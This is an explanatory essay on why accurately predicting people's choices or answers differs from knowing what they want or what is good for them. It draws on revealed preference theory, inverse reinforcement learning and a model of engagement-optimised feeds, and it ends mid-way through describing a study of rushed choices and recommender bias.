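# Predicting what a person will choose versus knowing what that person wants

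## Three things a predictor can be right about

Recommender systems predict which video someone will watch next, language models fill in questionnaires in place of a real person, and researchers have proposed models that would guess which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen. Such systems can be right about three different things: what a person will do, what that person says when asked, and what he or she would want on reflection. People tend to describe all three as knowing what someone wants, but a system can get one right and the others wrong. What is good for the person is a further question, because answering it requires a view about what makes a life go well.

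*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. Much of it works well. The milk never runs out, and the owner occasionally receives a sample of a food she had never heard of and turns out to like. But the pantry handles Doritos badly. The owner knows she can't resist crisps, so as a compromise she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry tracks what she eats but has no record of this compromise, so it replaces the small bags with large ones, then adds more large ones, and she ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to. The manufacturer's greed doesn't explain this, because the firm makes its money by selling pantries and only does well if owners like them in the long run.

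The example grew out of an earlier one in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). A party guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps before noticing, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. Refilling might be right if the guest loved the crisps, but the guest might instead be hoping that the bowl ends up on another table. The host and the pantry both rely on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring a person's preferences from their choices. *The Inversion Problem* takes its title from tasks like the pantry's, where the real goal is to identify a mental state that the behavioural data do not contain.

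### What would make each prediction correct

Suppose the pantry's software outputs "she will open a bag tonight". That is a *choice forecast*, a prediction of which option a person will take in a given situation. It is correct if she opens a bag, and a sensor on the cupboard door can show by morning whether she did.

What a person chooses can depend heavily on the situation, including what happens if they do nothing. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that switched from requiring new employees to sign up for the retirement savings plan to enrolling them unless they opted out. Six months after joining, between 25% and 43% of employees were enrolled under the old default, compared with 86% to 96% under the new one. A forecaster who knew everything about the employees but nothing about the default would have badly mispredicted enrollment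 under one default or the other.

When asked how many crisps she means to eat this week, the pantry's owner says, "One small bag." Her answer is a *self-report*, which is what a person says when asked about their attitudes, preferences or likely behaviour. A system that aims to predict self-reports is right when its answer matches hers, and a questionnaire is enough to check this. Digital twins, which are language models that use data about one real person to answer as that person would, are a recent attempt at this. The system can predict her answer perfectly even if she then eats a different amount and her answer turns out to be false.

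*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) models people who say in advance how likely they are to choose "yes" under hypothetical conditions *x*. Their stated answer follows one function, *m̃(x, η)*, and their actual choice follows another, *m(x, η)*, where *η* stands for things the person knows and the analyst does not. The two functions may differ because people misperceive their own situation or shade their answers. Even when they do neither, their answers may not match their choices, because something they could only guess at beforehand may come up between the question and the choice.

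*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews several further reasons from psychology to be cautious about self-reports: people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments, they can explain choices they did not make, and they often construct a preference only when asked for one. But self-reports can still be useful, according to the same paper. Someone who says she chose a response because it was helpful may be accurately describing how it struck her, even if she doesn't know which features made it seem helpful.

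Choices sometimes reveal what a person wants better than the person's own report does. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed what they wanted to an AI more effectively by making choices than by describing their preferences in writing. Many did not realise this and handed their decisions to the less accurate agent, which relied on their written descriptions.

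The owner's rule about small bags points to a different target, her *endorsed wish*, which is what a person would stand by wanting given adequate information and reflection. Philosophers dispute what counts as adequate. A prediction of an endorsed wish is correct if she would stand by that wish under those conditions. This is hard to check because most people never go through the full process, so there is no record of what they would have concluded.

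Researchers define what a person wants in different ways. In a note, Kleinberg and colleagues say that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. The earlier paper about the party host treats the preferences of the patient, long-run self as the person's actual ones, while granting that one might instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far the person still supports the way things went, judged by the preferences they hold at the end of a chosen period. The paper acknowledges that anyone who uses this definition must still specify how to elicit that judgment from the person.

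So the evidence is indirect, though there is a fair amount of it.

- Choices after experience are one source. Beshears and colleagues cite data in which new credit card holders pay four times the fees that experienced holders pay, and the difference looks much more like learning than like a taste for late fees that wears off.
- Commitments made in advance are another, and the small bags are one of these. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. No one paid them to do it, and 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.
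- Researchers can also just ask, in a way that gives people time to think. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, recommends surveys, deliberative exercises and studies that follow the same people over time.

Fee payments and phone limits are also choices, and survey answers are self-reports. They are better evidence of what a person wants than reaching for crisps is because of the circumstances in which people produce them, so anyone who uses them as evidence has to argue that those circumstances are the right ones.

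A person's *interests*, meaning what is good for that person, are separate from these three targets, and on some theories they differ even from the person's endorsed wishes. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates interests from endorsed wishes using Hume's view that someone can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while having any end at all, including one that harms them. A person who devotes their life to counting blades of grass, an example Gabriel discusses, may have made no factual mistake even though the counting damages their health and relationships.

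If a person's good is simply getting what she wants, there may be little room for a gap between what she wants and what is good for her. The gap can be large on the accounts of well-being that Gabriel regards as most widespread, which include things like physical health, security and social relationships. The theory of well-being also determines what data could check a claim about a person's interests. Gabriel holds that science cannot observe interests directly, but that researchers can collect information about what people believe makes their lives go well, and about what actually does.

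Published work does not always distinguish the three targets from one another or from interests. Beshears and colleagues define "normative preferences" as a person's actual interests, but look for them partly in what informed people choose and say, which mixes endorsed wishes with interests. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values), found that values, goals and preferences were used interchangeably throughout the literature. Lerman similarly complains that studies of online platforms conflate behaviour, preference and value.

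### Where the targets come apart

None of the gaps requires a smart pantry.

| Gap | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Choice against self-report | At one company, a third of the employees who thought they were saving too little planned to raise their contributions within two months (Beshears and colleagues) | Almost none of them did |
| Choice against self-report | In US figures published in 2002, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit (Beshears and colleagues) | 41% had stopped for a day or more in the past year and then gone back to smoking |
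| Self-report against endorsed wish | A young man says he wants to be an oncologist (Brown) | His mother asks how he would feel giving patients bad news several times a month, and on reflection he may not stand by it |
| Self-report against endorsed wish | A worker says she wants her pension in her employer's shares, believing them safer than a diversified fund | Once she understands the risk, she wants most of it moved |
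| Endorsed wish against interests | A smoker who knows the risks has thought it over and stands by smoking | Her health would be better if she stopped |

The worker is hypothetical. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which employees on average rated their employer's stock as the less risky investment, but that rating doesn't show what those employees would have wanted with better information. A philosopher who equates a person's good with what she wants when well informed would deny that the last row shows a gap.

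The table includes two smokers, one who wants to quit and one who is content to smoke. A system could make the same forecast for both, "will buy a packet tomorrow", and be right each time.

### What an accuracy score is a score of

Researchers usually test a predictor on held-out data. They set aside some of the choices or answers they have collected, build the system on the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-out answers. The accuracy score is the share of predictions that match. Using held-out data guards against rewarding a system that has only memorised the data it was built on.

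Kleinberg and colleagues describe how an algorithm that reads X-rays is built and tested. Its builders train a predictor on X-rays paired with radiologists' diagnoses, then compare its output on new X-rays with a radiologist's diagnoses of the same images. The builders want to capture the radiologist's expert judgment, but this test measures agreement with what radiologists say, which includes mistakes they make when tired. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. If the algorithm reproduced those errors, the test would count them as correct, just as it would the accurate diagnoses.

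Some invented numbers for the pantry make this concrete. Take 100 held-out evenings. The software predicts that the owner will open a bag on 80 of them and leave the crisps alone on the other 20. She opens a bag on 75 of the 80, and on 5 of the 20. That makes 90 correct predictions, or 90% accuracy. (A lazy rule that always predicted "yes" would have scored 80%, so the software beats it by ten points. A score means little without some such baseline.)

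Suppose the owner also keeps a diary, in which she records each morning whether, on reflection, she wanted crisps the night before. She writes "yes" for 30 of the 100 evenings, all of them among the 75. Measured against the diary, 50 of the software's predictions are correct. These are the 30 evenings when it predicted crisps and she wanted them, and the 20 when it predicted none and she wanted none. If the software improves until it predicts her eating without error, its score on eating rises from 90% to 100%, but its score against the diary stays at 50%.

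Other numbers would give a smaller gap, and for milk the two scores might be nearly equal. The diary is only a self-report, written in calmer conditions, so the second score does not measure how well the predictor identifies her endorsed wishes.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with language models as the subjects. The experimenters had instructed the language models to hold particular priorities, so they knew the intended answer. A statistical model whose inferred priorities could differ from the instructed ones predicted held-out choices better than a benchmark that acted optimally on the instructions. It scored better because it more accurately described what the language models did, whether or not they followed their instructions. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) caution against reading even that much into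 a good fit, because a theory flexible enough to approximate almost any pattern of behaviour gains little support from fitting the actual data.

Algorithms that predict choices accurately are already common. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) call modern algorithms sophisticated and accurate, and explain in the same passage why they fail to reflect what users prefer. If a system correctly predicts someone's choices, or her answers, nine times out of ten, what does that show about what she would stand by, or about what is good for her?

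Whether a predictor is likely to be right is a separate question from whether it has the authority to decide what is done. A doctor usually knows more than the patient about which treatment will work, but Beshears and colleagues point out that the doctor's authority is delegated and the patient is free to ignore the advice. If a pantry predicted its owner better than she predicts herself, would it have any claim to decide what goes in her cupboard?

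## Why a correct forecast of a choice leaves the want open

Economists have made a respectable case since 1938 for treating what people choose and what they want as the same thing. That year Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, which earlier economists had pictured as an amount of satisfaction inside the buyer's head. He replaced it with the rule that someone who buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B has revealed a preference for A over B. An economist can apply this rule without access to the buyer's mind.

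### The case for reading wants off choices

An economist can check the rule's consequences. Someone who has revealed a preference for A over B should not buy B on another day when A is still affordable, and longer chains of purchases should not form a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A). Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases at known prices contains no such loops, some utility function exists that those purchases maximise. This brings utility back, but only as a compact description of the choices. On the strictest reading, "she prefers blueberries to huckleberries" just means that she takes the blueberries when she can have either, so a perfect forecaster of her choices would know everything about her preferences.

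The reasons for inferring wants only from choices deserve to be taken seriously, even by someone who finds the method too strict. Choices are observable, and they require the chooser to give something up. A man who spends his evenings reading Russian novels gives up other uses of that time, which he wouldn't do by merely saying he wants to read more of them. The method also keeps analysts from relying on guesses about other people's minds. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue for relaxing it, but they fairly describe its defenders' fears. Once economists allow that people make mistakes, "mistake" can become a free parameter that fits any behaviour, and an economist who sets aside what people choose may end up imposing his own view of what is good for them.

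### One ranking, and what it leaves out

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objects that economists use a single preference ranking for too many purposes. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he writes that the ranking is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually does. Sen says that someone with no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent, but "must be a bit of a fool".

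Sen distinguishes two motives, sympathy and commitment, that a single preference ranking does not separate. Suppose two people each give £50 to a famine appeal. One gives because the pictures distress her and giving relieves the distress, which is sympathy. The other is not especially upset and would have enjoyed the £50 more, but he thinks he owes it, which is commitment. A forecaster who predicts both donations correctly has still not learned that the motives differ. The difference would show if a stranger paid on their behalf, because she would feel better, while he might feel that he still had not done his part. Sen argues that economists need a richer structure than one ranking to account for commitment, including "metarankings", which rank whole sets of preferences against one another. For example, a daily smoker might rank having no taste for cigarettes above having one.

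A strict follower of Samuelson can reply that the theory was only ever meant to fill the last of Sen's four roles, describing choices. That position is consistent, but if "prefers" means only "would choose", then a system that predicts a person's choices identifies their preferences by definition, and we can't infer that it also identifies what would satisfy them or what they think they should do.

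Daniel Hausman's objection is harder to avoid in this way, because it concerns how choices come about. A preference leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Suppose Ana likes the Italian café better than the French one, but walks to the French one because she expects to find a friend there. Someone who inferred her taste in cafés from her choice would get it backwards. Such cases are common in game theory, where each player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) uses attempts to apply revealed preference there as his most vivid evidence. He thinks economists were right to want testable theories, but wrongly concluded that those theories couldn't mention mental states. A theory can refer to beliefs and still be testable if the beliefs and preferences together predict something. Hausman advises abandoning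 the notion of revealed preference altogether.

### The man who drinks petrol

An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams separates the forecast from the want. In *Internal and external reasons*, an essay about what it takes for someone to have a reason to act, he imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams leaves open whether the man drinks it. Suppose he does, and that someone who knew his habits had predicted, "He will mix what's in that bottle with tonic and drink it."

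The forecast is correct, and the man did choose petrol over everything else in the cupboard. But a helper who inferred from this that he prefers petrol would mistakenly buy him more.

Defenders of revealed preference will reply that the helper has described the options badly. The man chose what he took to be gin, so he revealed a preference for gin. This is right, but only someone who already knows what he believed can say it, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge. The drinking alone is equally consistent with the man wanting gin and thinking he has found some, or knowing that the bottle contains petrol and wanting to harm himself.

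Williams points out that the man's desire can be described in two ways. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because he falsely believes it is gin. He also wants to drink gin, and falsely believes this bottle will provide it. Both descriptions predict tonight's behaviour equally well. They differ on what he will do once someone tells him the bottle contains petrol, because a man who wants gin will put the glass down and look for another bottle. If a system is scored only on what people do while they are still mistaken, its score will not favour the description that mentions gin.

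Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, though if he did drink it he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. This misreading is fairly easy to fix because it rests on a single false belief. A sniff of the bottle would correct it, and everyone, including the man, would then agree about what he had wanted.

### Sonar, and the tired radiologist

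Kleinberg and colleagues, who coined the term "inversion problem" for tasks like the smart pantry's, compare behavioural data to a submarine commander's sonar data. She has no windows, so she has to infer what is out there from how long each pulse of sound takes to come back. Physics lets her convert that time into a distance using the speed of sound in water, which depends on things like temperature, pressure and salinity. If sound travels at 1,500 metres a second and the echo takes two seconds, the object is 1,500 metres away (half of the 3,000-metre round trip). If the water is colder and sound travels at 1,450 metres a second, the same two-second echo means the object is 1,450 metres away. A program that learned from past pings to predict the timing of the next echo to the millisecond would still not have worked out the distance to the object.

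According to Kleinberg and colleagues, behaviour is more misleading than an echo time, which no one mistakes for a picture of the sea, because behaviour looks as if it directly shows what a person wants. For example, a report that a radiologist writes when she is tired looks just like her expert opinion.

More data only partly fixes this. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large sample, but mistakes that lean the same way do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rested radiologists report a faint kind of fracture in 60 of every 100 X-rays that show it, tired ones report it in 30 of every 100, and half the training images come from each group. Overall, radiologists report the fracture 45% of the time, so their most likely verdict is "no fracture". With a thousand such images, a predictor might estimate the 45% roughly, and with ten million it would estimate it almost exactly. The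 extra images make it better at forecasting what radiologists write, but it also settles more firmly on "no fracture", which is wrong for every one of these X-rays.

Data on how many hours each radiologist had worked would help more, because the software could then predict what a rested radiologist would say. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't collect this. But the data would be useful only to someone who already thinks that rested verdicts are closer to the radiologist's real judgement. Such records show that verdicts change over a shift, but the claim that later verdicts are worse comes from psychology and medicine. Fatigue is also only one source of error. Radiologists can neglect how rare a condition is, or feel that a positive result is "due" after a run of negatives. In one experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, a large share of radiologists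 failed to notice a gorilla superimposed on an X-ray.

Comparing more automatic actions with more deliberate ones also helps. Where the two disagree, the behaviour may not reflect what the person wants. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that putting more weight on the deliberate actions yields a less biased estimate, but not necessarily an unbiased one. To reduce the bias further, the analyst has to extrapolate to a degree of deliberation that nobody in the data showed. This requires a mathematical model of how the bias changes with deliberation, such as whether it falls quickly beyond the observed range or levels off.

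Working back from choices to wants can be useful even when it is incomplete. People click on search results near the top of the page more than the quality of those results warrants. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking, and search engineers improved their rankings by allowing for it. The engineers needed an account of how people read a page, but they managed without knowing much else about what the searchers had in mind.

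### Three minds behind one behaviour

Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not work out what that person wants without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer goals from behaviour. A *policy*, π, gives the action a person takes in every situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what they want by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An account of the person is a pair (p, R), and it fits if putting R into p yields the observed behaviour, p(R) = π.

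The observer sees the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. Every reward function fits π when paired with some planner, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

For example, a canteen might offer cake and fruit for dessert, and one customer might choose the cake every day. The table lists four possible accounts of his choice, with invented values.

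| Account of the customer | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How he chooses | What he takes | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Cake | Fruit |
| No goals | 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless of value | Cake | Either |
| Biased | 0.4 | 1 | Adds 0.7 to whatever is at eye level, then takes the higher total; the cake is at eye level | Cake | Fruit |

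Anyone holding any of these accounts would forecast cake every day and score 100%. They would disagree completely about what to serve him.

The rational, anti-rational and goalless customers correspond to pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy. In the anti-rational pair, the sign of everything the person values is reversed and the planner aims for the worst outcome instead of the best, so the two changes cancel. They cancel in every situation, so watching the customer choose between tea and coffee, or between jobs, would not reveal the reversal. This problem is worse than other ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling all the rewards, for example, leaves behaviour unchanged, but it also leaves the order of preference unchanged, so it would not lead a helper astray.

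Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that any way of acting is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some possible reward function. The canteen example shows where the half comes from. Suppose values run from −1 to 1. Serving cake to a customer who values cake at −1 and fruit at 1 gives him a loss of 2, the largest possible, and serving fruit is just as bad if his values are reversed. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected loss of 1 in either case, and she can't guarantee a smaller one, however well she forecasts what the customer will take.

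Working systems avoid this problem by making an assumption about the planner. Revealed preference assumes that the planner is perfect, which amounts to picking the table's rational row and ignoring the others. A common, milder assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the customer takes cake on four days out of five, this assumption implies that he values cake more than fruit by ln 4, or about 1.4. If he chooses cake because of the height of the shelf, watching him for another year will make that estimate more precise but no more correct.

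### Why the simplest account does not win

Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the anti-rational customer, however absurd that customer seems. Scientists routinely use simplicity to choose between theories, since infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. Most of *Occam's razor is insufficient* is about why this method fails here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short extra instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") turns any account that fits into a description of the behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The degenerate accounts are all close to this minimum, because "he values whatever he does", "he values the opposite and always fails" and "he values nothing and does this anyway"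 each add only a line or two to that description. A preference for simplicity therefore favours them.

Describing the biased customer takes a fact about shelves and a number for how strongly they sway him, but describing a real person takes thousands of such facts. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how large it is for any given individual. A full account would have to answer both questions, but the behaviour doesn't determine which answers describe a bias and which describe a taste. People's own judgements about what is rational are inconsistent too. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 what the rational choice was in a famous puzzle about gambles, they got different answers, and some people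 changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The last part of the case, that realistic accounts are more complex, is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the realistic account the shortest. Even without such a language, the shortest description of what a person does might include their actual goals and habits of thought, in which case the realistic account would also be close to the minimum. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to an account, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite.

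Other people's wants may still be knowable. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses, and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also conclude that these assumptions cannot come from observing behaviour alone.

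### Forecasts under changed conditions

The best defense of prediction is that these examples use weak forecasters. It is easy to predict that a man will drink from a bottle he believes is gin. It is much harder to predict that he will put it down if someone tells him it is petrol, finish it if the warning is in a language he can't read, and choose the same drink whether the menu lists it first or last. A system that got all of this right would seem to have detected that he wants gin.

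If the canteen moves its fruit to eye level, the biased customer's totals become 1.7 for fruit and 0.4 for cake, so he switches, while the other three customers in the table go on taking cake. This change distinguishes him from the others, which years of observing ordinary lunches could not do. Held-out tests seldom reveal such differences, because they usually draw on the same conditions as the training data, such as cake at eye level.

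Köszegi and Rabin use bets to show how far the approach can go when people hold mistaken beliefs. In their example, a woman sees a fair coin land heads six times. A correct bet on tails wins her $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins her $1 with probability 0.55. She bets on tails. If all she wants is the best chance of winning the dollar, this makes sense only if she thinks tails is more than 55% likely. After six tails, she makes the opposite bet. The natural conclusion is that she believes a side that hasn't come up for a while is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

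Knowing her mistake makes her other choices easier to interpret. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. Each time she ties the blueberries to the side she wrongly thinks is more likely. If she puts tails at 60% after six heads, she believes her request gives her a 60% chance of blueberries, while the opposite request would give her 40%, so she likes blueberries better. An economist who assumed she made no mistake would have to say that she likes betting on changes of side, and could not infer which berries she prefers. Köszegi and Rabin take this as an answer to the charge of paternalism, because the conclusion about what she wants comes from her own behaviour, even when she fails to act on that want.

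The same technique works on beliefs about oneself. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a diner who bets on what she will order later. She bets on the full entrée when hungry and on the appetiser when full, but her actual order depends only on how hungry she is when she places it. Her bets show that she mispredicts her own choices, and the pattern of her mistakes suggests that she underestimates how much her appetite will change.

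This cannot overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they had already granted the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. After the customer switches to fruit, someone can still insist that he is a rational man who wants whatever is at eye level, or an anti-rational man who hates it. Köszegi and Rabin give a reason not to worry about such theories. They call them "wacky" and point out that a theory of mistakes that carries over from coins to berries to the stock market explains far more. That seems right as a way of doing research, but it is still a judgement about which wants are believable, and the analysis takes it as a premise.

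A predictor that stays right when a person's beliefs, the framing of the choice and the time for thought change rules out many accounts of what that person wants. Choosing among the remaining accounts requires assumptions of differing strength, two of which hardly anyone would dispute. The weakest is that people mostly try to get what they want and often succeed, which rules out the anti-rational customer. The analyst must also assume that certain wants stay the same when conditions change, as Köszegi and Rabin do when they suppose that a woman's liking for money does not depend on how a coin lands.

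Economists also make the natural assumption, usually without noticing, that what a person wants does not depend on whether she has an alternative. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a woman who chooses cake over a painful death. Her choice does not strictly imply that she would be better off being given cake than being killed painfully, because she might like a painful death when it is imposed on her and dislike it whenever she has an alternative. She would then choose the cake every time, and no choice could reveal that she likes the imposed death, since any choice gives her an alternative. The example is deliberately ridiculous, but it shows that classical revealed preference already relies on assumptions no choice can test, so a method that allows for mistakes is not uniquely suspect for needing such assumptions.

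The assumption most open to dispute is about which conditions reveal what a person wants. In the petrol case, the man who knows what is in the bottle is plainly better placed to choose than the man who doesn't. It is less clear whether having more time to think also helps. If someone takes cake when hurried and fruit after ten minutes' reflection, many people would say that they really want the fruit. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite research in which quick, practised responses turn out better than deliberate ones, at least in predictable and familiar settings. Forecasting both choices perfectly would not show which one to honour.

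Kleinberg and colleagues mention a pattern in which someone would rather have $5 today than $10 tomorrow, but would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 next Saturday. A standard model, which the economist David Laibson developed in 1997, multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate by a factor β. If β is 0.4 and we ignore any further discount for waiting, tomorrow's $10 counts as only $4, so she prefers $5 today. Next week's $5 and $10 count as $2 and $4, so she prefers the $10. The model predicts both choices equally well whether the 0.4 reflects a weakness she would like to be rid of or how much more she cares about today.

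## When better prediction of behaviour serves people worse

A correct forecast that someone will take $5 today over $10 tomorrow can harm her when a company uses it to decide what to offer her next, though the forecast does no harm by itself. Recommender systems use forecasts this way when they put whatever a user is most likely to click on or watch at the top of her screen. If their predictions track something other than what she wants, making them more accurate could leave her worse off. A 2022 theoretical model shows how this could happen, and several studies of real users give some idea of the size of the problem.

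### Two selves in one session

The model comes from the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues about the party host and the bowl of crisps. The paper starts from a puzzling finding that people induced to stop using social media in experiments did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. The model assumes a platform that only wants its users to be happy and takes longer sessions as a sign that they are. This assumption leaves out the obvious explanation, that platforms put advertising revenue ahead of their users.

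The user in the model scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control of her session. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, but only gets to decide when the impulsive self isn't interested. Four numbers describe the session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
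- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her reflective interest continues. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

The session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. If *q* is 0.8, there is a one-in-five chance of this after each item, so the phase lasts five items on average, or 1/(1 − *q*) in general. Each item gives her a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second phase she would like to leave, but stays for as long as each item hooks her. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and may not happen at all if the last item she wanted doesn't hook her. Every item in it costs her *W*, because she gets nothing from it and could have been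 doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Both formulas apply only while she still visits the app. Her reflective self decides whether to open it, knowing what her impulsive self is like, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

### Ten items, worth ten or nothing

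Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* starts at 2, so an item she wants is worth twice as much as what she would otherwise be doing. The table applies the formulas to four kinds of content.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her reflective interest for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
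| Padded out | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Raising *q* to 0.9 doubles both the length of the session, from five items to ten, and her benefit. Raising *p* to 5/6 also doubles the session, but her benefit falls to zero because the five items she would rather have skipped offset the five she wanted. A platform that records only how long she stayed can't distinguish these cases. Neither could a well-meaning developer of a browser plug-in that re-ranks her feed by what she engages with. Asking her how long she had meant to stay would help, since she would say ten items in the first case and five in the second.

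Padded content can keep a user watching for longer without appealing to impulse. If instructional videos take twice as long to get to the point, she may stay for ten items and get less out of the session than she used to get from five. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best content available, it must either appeal more to impulse or hold her interest for longer with less valuable items.

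In the model, better forecasts can also leave the user worse off. Suppose a platform's videos differ only in how moreish they are. At first the platform can barely tell which ones keep people watching, and it serves a mix with *p* at 0.5. Sessions last six items on average, and the user's benefit is 4. As its forecasts improve, it raises *p* to 0.75, which lengthens sessions to eight items and reduces the benefit to 2. With perfect forecasts, it finds the mix that keeps the user watching longest, at *p* = 5/6, and the benefit falls to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, if only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero.

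If the platform goes even slightly past 5/6, her expected benefit turns negative and she stops visiting, so her sessions drop from ten items to none. The platform would see one of its most engaged users suddenly quit after every change had seemed to please her for a long time.

Content that hooks the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self as well, so platforms should not necessarily remove everything moreish. Suppose *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the average session from five items to six and raises the user's benefit from 5 to 6, so over that range longer sessions do mean a happier user. Above 0.5 her benefit falls, and it reaches zero at a *p* of about 0.9, when sessions average between thirteen and fourteen items.

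Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a platform can safely maximise engagement if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.05, average values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best available content would give a ten-item session worth 10. Their theorem then guarantees that the content with the longest sessions is worth at least about 8.9. Session lengths alone can't show whether a real feed meets these conditions.

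### Does the impulsive self count for nothing?

The zero in the table depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. The impulsive self presumably enjoys the items it finds hard to resist, but the model's measure of benefit excludes that enjoyment. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is a good hour, even if the viewer's reflective self later disapproves, will think this exclusion unfairly determines the result.

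The objection changes the numbers considerably. If each of the five extra items gives her an enjoyment of *u*, the benefit of the moreish session is 5 + 5(*u* − 1), or 5*u*. If *u* is 1, the session is worth 5, the same as the short session she started with. If *u* is 2, it is worth 10, the same as the session that held her reflective interest throughout. So she gains nothing only if her impulsive enjoyment is worthless. The claim that her gain can't be inferred from session length needs a much weaker assumption, that *u* is not 2.

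The model also assumes, for simplicity, that past use doesn't change what the user enjoys later, as it would with an addictive drug, and that she correctly estimates what a visit will be worth to her. It shows that more engagement need not mean more benefit to the user, but it doesn't estimate *p* for any actual platform.

### Rushed choices and the Facebook audit

If automatic choices are a poorer guide to what people want, an algorithm trained on them should make larger mistakes than one trained on careful choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this using people's tendency to favour members of their own group. In its first experiment, run in a laboratory, 981 people in the US each picked four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signalled a race and gender. Some participants had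 fifteen minutes and a slow timer, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds.

Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers trained one recommender algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by someone from the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

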